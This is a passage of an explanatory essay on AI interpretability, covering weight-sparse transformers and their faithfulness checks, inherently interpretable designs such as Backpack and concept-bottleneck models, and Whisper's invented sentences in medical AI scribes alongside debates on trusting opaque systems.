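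McCoy and colleagues had to guess which shortcut BERT might be using before they could design a test for it. Here, Gao and colleagues could work out from the mechanism which inputs would expose its weakness. But the bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotes. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

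### What the curve measures

The sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with about the same loss. For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. One would expect this trade-off from the usual account of neural networks.

Gao and colleagues improved the tradeoff between capability and readability by making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The wider model predicted better and had smaller circuits. It has more possible connections to choose from, and each neuron ends up with fewer connections on average. Longer training also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

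The plot does not show how much computation the models use. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of equal ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but scattered nonzero weights would have to be processed on its more flexible circuits, which can do only about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

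OpenAI's researchers couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as an open problem. The number of connections in a circuit, measured on tasks with two possible answers, is only a proxy for how well a person can understand it. More capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

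In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Leo Gao (posting as leogao, 2025) writes that the method will probably never be used to train leading models directly. The main hope is to build one fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and learn from it how such networks generally work.

Another possibility is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce a single quote.

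### Checks in 2026

The main result has mostly held up, but the circuits may be less trustworthy than they look. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

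Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Deleting enough parts of a network can evidently create a mechanism that the full network doesn't use.

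Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name, or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Both methods work when the two people differ in gender, as they always did in the examples used for pruning. With two people of the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits almost never did. Those circuits had kept the second method, while the full model must have been relying mainly on the first.

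Drori switched off parts of the model by setting them to zero rather than to their average, and acknowledges that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits. Those circuits would also have been larger, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. This concern about faithfulness is weaker for the bracket circuit, because predictions based on it held in the complete model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without pruning. They removed one weight at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If removing the weight had raised the loss by 0.004, for example, then to pass, restoring it in those places had to lower the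 loss by at least 0.003, and restoring it everywhere else could lower it by at most 0.001. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights tested had no reliable description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

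Limiting how many neurons are active at once may take fewer resources than restricting the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's small network could be active on any token. Another language model described what each neuron responds to, then used the description to pick out new passages that activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for those of a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model, which had 1,024.

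### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the idea that people must choose between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should use inherently interpretable models instead. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. They also point out that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they can't know from experience that one would have been less accurate.

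Rudin is optimistic because many different models often predict an outcome about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret. US courts have used it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. CORELS, a method Rudin helped develop, found three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

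Much of this evidence comes from structured data, or tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a defendant's age. Text has no such columns, and a word's contribution depends on the words around it. A language model therefore has to construct its own features, and these have outperformed the ones engineers used to supply by hand.

The sparse models partly support Rudin. They can match a dense model's loss with much simpler circuits, so a network does not need tangled circuits to predict that well. But they had to be larger and use at least 100 times as much computation, so a developer with a fixed budget who chose sparsity would end up with a much weaker model. The sparse models tested were also small, and nobody has shown that an equally readable version of a leading model exists.

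Rudin's advice is about decisions, and a language model doesn't have to make a text-based decision alone. A hospital could use one to extract facts from a patient's notes, then apply a short list of rules to those facts. Anyone could check the rules, but the extraction would remain opaque, and a mistake there would carry over into the decision.

### Cheaper designs that leave more unread

Other readable designs cost far less than sparse weights because they make only part of the network readable. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word 16 vectors that stay the same in any context. For "science", one favours words such as "fiction" and another favours "replication". To predict the next token, the model adds up the vectors of all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight:

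output = sum over all words j and vectors k of (weight of vector k of word j) × (vector k of word j)

The token scores depend linearly on this sum, so an engineer can list the tokens whose scores a vector raises and know that the list holds in every sentence. For "nurse", "CEO" and similar words, the tenth vector carried much of the gender stereotype. Hewitt and colleagues measured bias as the ratio of the favoured pronoun's probability to the other's, where 1 would mean no bias. Deleting the tenth vector lowered this ratio from 4.34 to 2.88. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the word vectors, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done, lowered it only from 7.02 to 6.72.

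| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on web text | Guessing a passage's last word | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 170 million | 20.1 | 37.5% | 76.3% |
| Transformer | 124 million | 20.2 | 34.9% | 81.9% |

The Backpack model needed 37% more parameters to match an ordinary transformer's perplexity. It was better at using long passages but clearly worse at grammar, which perplexity does not show. Much of the process also remains opaque, because an ordinary transformer computes the weights in the sum. An engineer can see that the tenth vector of "nurse" counted heavily, but not why. Hewitt and colleagues say that no architecture is inherently interpretable, and they did not test larger models.

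Concept bottleneck models go further by naming the readable parts. The network has to express its activations as human-defined concepts before it makes the final prediction. Using only those concepts usually makes the predictions worse, so many designs add an unconstrained channel for other information, as the review *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

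The largest example is Steerling-8B, from the start-up Guide Labs, which has 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model also learns about three times as many unnamed concepts for itself. The score of every candidate token then splits exactly into three parts:

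score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

For the token "dose", the named concepts might contribute 2.8, the unnamed concepts 0.9 and the remainder 0.3. All the concepts together would then account for 3.7 of 4.0, or 92.5%, but the named ones for only 70%. Madsen and colleagues report an average of 87.6% for Steerling-8B, which includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that a person can read from labels is smaller. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but they kept the remainder because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

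The concept layer adds about 4% to Steerling-8B's parameters. On seven standard tests, the model averaged 51.6, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on scores.

Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data and found no sign that the penalty grows with scale. Loss even fell faster with added computation in the concept models, but the researchers attribute this partly to the smallest concept models, where the concept layer was larger than the rest of the network and held back performance.

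Steerling-8B's concepts enter just before the final prediction. An engineer can see that a concept such as "medicine" raised the score of "dose", but still has to investigate the ordinary transformer below to learn how the text activated that concept. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that a single stage near the output may reveal little about the layers below, and proposes placing concepts at several depths.

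## Whisper in hospitals, trust in a system that cannot be inspected

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser with public weights. Other companies built it into products, including tools that record conversations between doctors and patients. Its transcripts are usually accurate, but they occasionally contain whole sentences that nobody spoke, and nothing in the text distinguishes these from the rest. Doctors and patients can't inspect the network, so they need another basis for deciding whether to trust its transcripts.

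### From three components to one network

For decades, speech recognisers combined three components. An acoustic model scored how well each moment of a recording matched each speech sound, such as "v" or "n". A pronunciation dictionary listed the speech sounds in each word. A language model, often a trigram model, scored how likely the words were in that order. The recogniser then searched for:

best words = the words that maximise P(sound | words) × P(words)

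IBM's group adapted this formula for Candide. If a recogniser typed "orchestra violence" instead of "orchestra violins", an engineer could compare the two factors for each phrase and see which one had caused the mistake. Each word also had to match a stretch of the recording through its listed pronunciation. The recogniser might mistake a cough for a short word, but it was unlikely to produce a long sentence from silence because the match would be so poor.

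In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) replaced these components with a single transformer of up to 1.55 billion parameters. It works like a neural translator, but takes in 30 seconds of sound instead of a source sentence and produces a transcript instead of a translation.

Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". They trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, or about 78 years of continuous listening. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits the variety of these recordings with making Whisper robust to noise and unfamiliar accents.

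Many web transcripts also contain words that nobody said aloud, such as the names of the speakers. Early versions of Whisper therefore predicted speakers' names, almost always incorrectly. OpenAI's researchers corrected this by training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

Silence causes a similar problem. Whisper was trained to output a special "no speech" marker for segments without speech. If it predicts words anyway, the audio does little to constrain them, and the decoder can produce whatever is common in transcripts. Web videos often end with thanks to the viewers, so "Thanks for watching" is a likely result.

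OpenAI's published code has a safeguard that, by default, drops a segment if the "no speech" marker has a probability above 0.6, unless the average log-probability of the predicted tokens is above −1. A stock phrase can pass this check because it is predictable. Suppose the network gives "Thanks", "for", "watching" and the end of the text probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.25, so the program keeps the sentence even if "no speech" had a probability of 0.8.

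The Language Log post *Psychotic Whisper* argues that a recogniser is more likely to invent text if it goes directly from sound to letters, without a dictionary in between. But the post adds that Whisper's competitors probably work this way too, so this design can't fully explain why Whisper invents text.

### Counting invented sentences

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invents text when transcribing recorded speech. They used interviews in which people told stories from their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments, averaging 10 seconds, and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May.

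Running everything twice helped the researchers find invented text, because it often changed between runs. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers checked these by hand.

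They confirmed invented text in 187 segments (1.4%). Across both runs, 312 of 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained it. The true figure is probably higher, since this method misses invented text that was identical in both runs.

Of the 312 transcripts, Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% as harmful. Violence, sexual remarks or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, while 8% imitated a video presenter or linked to a website. A few transcripts belonged to more than one group. The categories are broad enough to include both "That's my daughter", added to a story about a cat, and a passage in which a boy with an umbrella "killed a number of people".

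Speakers with aphasia had more invented text in their transcripts:

| | Aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Segments with invented text | 92 (1.7%) | 95 (1.2%) |
| Average share of the recording without a voice | 41% | 15% |

Long pauses probably explain part of the gap, because Whisper was more likely to invent text in segments with more silence. But they don't seem to explain all of it. Speakers with aphasia still had a higher rate when the researchers compared only segments with similar speakers, speaking speeds and pauses.

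Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable invented text on the 187 segments. But the researchers had chosen those segments because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favours its rivals. For a better comparison, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested Whisper and recognisers from the same five companies on 6,185 longer segments. They again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of segments. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 53 of the 56 cases.

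These transcripts date from October 2023, and Whisper has changed since. When Koenecke and colleagues reran their 187 segments that December, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text.

The usual accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. Word error rate compares a transcript with what the speaker said:

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) / words spoken

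On a 200-word recording, a recogniser that mishears ten words has an error rate of 5%, and so does one that gets every word right but adds an invented ten-word sentence. A reader can often guess what "orchestra violence" should have been, but has no way to recognise an invented sentence that fits the context.

The risk of invented text also grows with the length of the recording. If each 10-second segment independently had a 1.2% chance of containing invented text, a ten-minute recording would have a 52% chance of containing some.

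### Warning signs inside the network

Whisper's weights are public, so researchers have looked inside it for the cause of its invented text. Most of this work uses recordings without speech, so any words in the transcript are invented. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), they also listed the most common invented phrases so that a program could delete them. But a program that relies only on this list would also delete a "thank you" that someone actually said.

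Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a simple linear classifier can use the encoder's activations to separate recordings that lead to invented text from those that don't. By changing features from a sparse autoencoder, they reduced the share of non-speech recordings with invented text from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The starting rate is much higher than Barański's 40.3%, so these figures evidently depend on the choice of sounds and settings.

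*Calm-Whisper* (2025) traced most of the inventions in its test to 3 of the 20 attention heads in each decoder layer. Retraining those heads reduced inventions on non-speech recordings by over 80%. So researchers can find and partly repair the fault without fully understanding how Whisper works. But a repair that works on traffic noise or music may not work on an interview with long pauses.

Other speech recognisers may also pick up Whisper's tendency to invent text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained some of them, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. This training doesn't necessarily pass on the fault, though, since *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than the original on long recordings.

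### Medical notes without a recording

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that the tool had been used in an estimated 7 million medical visits. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors could have serious results. Nabla had trained its version further on medical language. The company said it knew about the hallucinations and was working on them, and it required clinicians to edit and approve each note.

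But Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". The 1% figure from the aphasia study doesn't apply directly to these visits, because Nabla had modified the network and the recordings were different. Without the audio, nobody could measure the figure for them.

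In AI scribes like Nabla's, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model turns it into a medical note. Either stage can introduce an error, and not every scribe uses Whisper, so later findings apply to whole products rather than to Whisper alone.

In Ontario, government testers found problems with all 20 vendors they evaluated. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that more than half of the vendors' products gave incorrect medical information, 45% fabricated content and 30% omitted information. These are percentages of products rather than of notes, so they don't show how often each product made these errors. A consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objected that the tests were several years old, but the C.D. Howe Institute says the findings cover tools in use through summer 2025.

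Ontario gave accuracy little weight when choosing vendors. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in the province counted for as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. CP24 (2026) adds that users did not have to confirm that they had checked a note. The minister responsible replied that doctors still make the final decisions.

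In England, 27 different AI scribes were in use by August 2026, when the patient watchdog Healthwatch England published a warning about them. One patient read in a scribe's note that they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage, but the test result was "null demyelination". Another note recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that patients are often the ones who notice such errors. The UK regulator had not classified scribes as medical devices, so they didn't have to pass its tests of safety and effectiveness before use.

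Hospitals have a good reason to want these tools. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) describes an evaluation of more than 17,000 encounters. The evaluation found that scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation and gave clinicians 23.5% more time in direct contact with patients. Hassey and Gooch accept these figures but question whether they measure what matters.

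The most detailed count of errors comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used language models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors. Each suspected error then went through two more language-model checks meant to refute it. At least one error survived in 177 notes (31.3%). Some notes described a physical examination even though the consultation took place by telephone.

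Two clinicians who reviewed samples confirmed 32 of the 33 surviving errors they saw. The total still depends on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues gave a language model more lenient instructions for accepting an error, the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. One of the three scribes received written transcripts instead of audio, so speech recognition can't have caused its mistakes.

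### What makes people trust an answer

Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study suggested that readers of machine translations can be slow to lose trust when an error is fluent. Later experiments tested whether a language model's explanation helps people judge its answers.

Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), showed people a model's answers to factual questions along with its explanations. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, using two measures:

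- Calibration is how well confidence matches the actual share of right answers.
- Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right. Someone who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which three are wrong.

People's judgments did worse than the model's own confidence on both measures. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as an admission of doubt for an uncertain answer, people improved on both measures.

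This remedy is limited by how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews the evidence on this. When a right answer and a wrong one are picked at random, the right one typically has the higher confidence 70–85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of the paper's examples, withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of the right ones.

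In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people's reliance on a model's answers. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though broken links or worthless pages would presumably not have helped. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

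The difference makes sense, because an explanation comes from the same model as the answer, while a source lets the reader check the answer against something independent. For a medical note, the closest equivalent to a source is the recording. But neither experiment involved medical notes, and a busy doctor may open fewer sources than a study participant.

### Trust by record or by reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not demand explanations from accurate systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain, but trials showed that both drugs help. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments that had a convincing rationale but no good evidence. London would therefore require careful tests of a system's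 accuracy at the specific task people will use it for.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reached a similar view of computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept Humphreys's point that some processes are essentially opaque to humans, but argue that a person can still be justified in trusting a result if the process reliably produces correct ones. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the code and its results, checks that small changes in the assumptions don't greatly change the outcome, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

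One objection is that a system's good record may not hold when conditions change. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because those in the data had survived more often, but they had done so because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have denied such patients that care. The researchers found the problem because they could read the model's rules, which supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models.

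A second objection is that even a system with an excellent record could leave people without knowledge of the rules behind decisions about them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to know these rules so that they can plan, object to mistakes and hold institutions responsible.

### Whisper as a test of both views

Whisper had a strong record in 2022, but a hospital could not tell from word error rates which sentences were invented, or even that Whisper was inventing whole sentences. This does less to refute London than to show how demanding his condition is. A useful record has to count the errors that matter in the setting where the system will be used, and for the people who will depend on it. Mei and colleagues found, for example, that Whisper ranked third of six recognisers for speakers with the mildest type of aphasia and last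 for those with the most severe.

Even a suitable test can miss a rare error. If 1% of passages contain invented text, an auditor has to check about 300 random passages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Test results may also be out of date. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so a buyer can't be sure that the same versions are now on sale.

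Explaining how Whisper works would not have solved the problem either. Koenecke and colleagues found the invented text by comparing transcripts with what people had said, without needing to explain Whisper's weights. A doctor who understood every activation would still need the recording to know what the patient said. Internal measurements are more useful for flagging sentences that depend little on the audio, so that someone can check them.

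What people are owed also depends on what the system does. The patient with the wrong diagnosis needed the real test result and a corrected record, not an account of how the scribe had dropped the word "null". If a system instead decided who gets treatment, no recording could supply the reasons Vredenburgh has in mind.

A hospital that keeps the audio can check individual sentences of a note, but listening to a full ten-minute consultation would take longer than the two or three minutes a scribe saves. A tool could reduce the work by linking each sentence to the matching seconds of audio and flagging text that was transcribed where a speech detector found silence. The hospital could also check a random sample of notes to estimate its own error rate. Because recordings of medical visits are sensitive, it might delete them after a fixed period for corrections.

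Omissions are harder to catch this way, because a missing sentence has no link to click. One note that Healthwatch collected left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. To notice the omission, someone has to go through the whole recording or remember what the consultant said.
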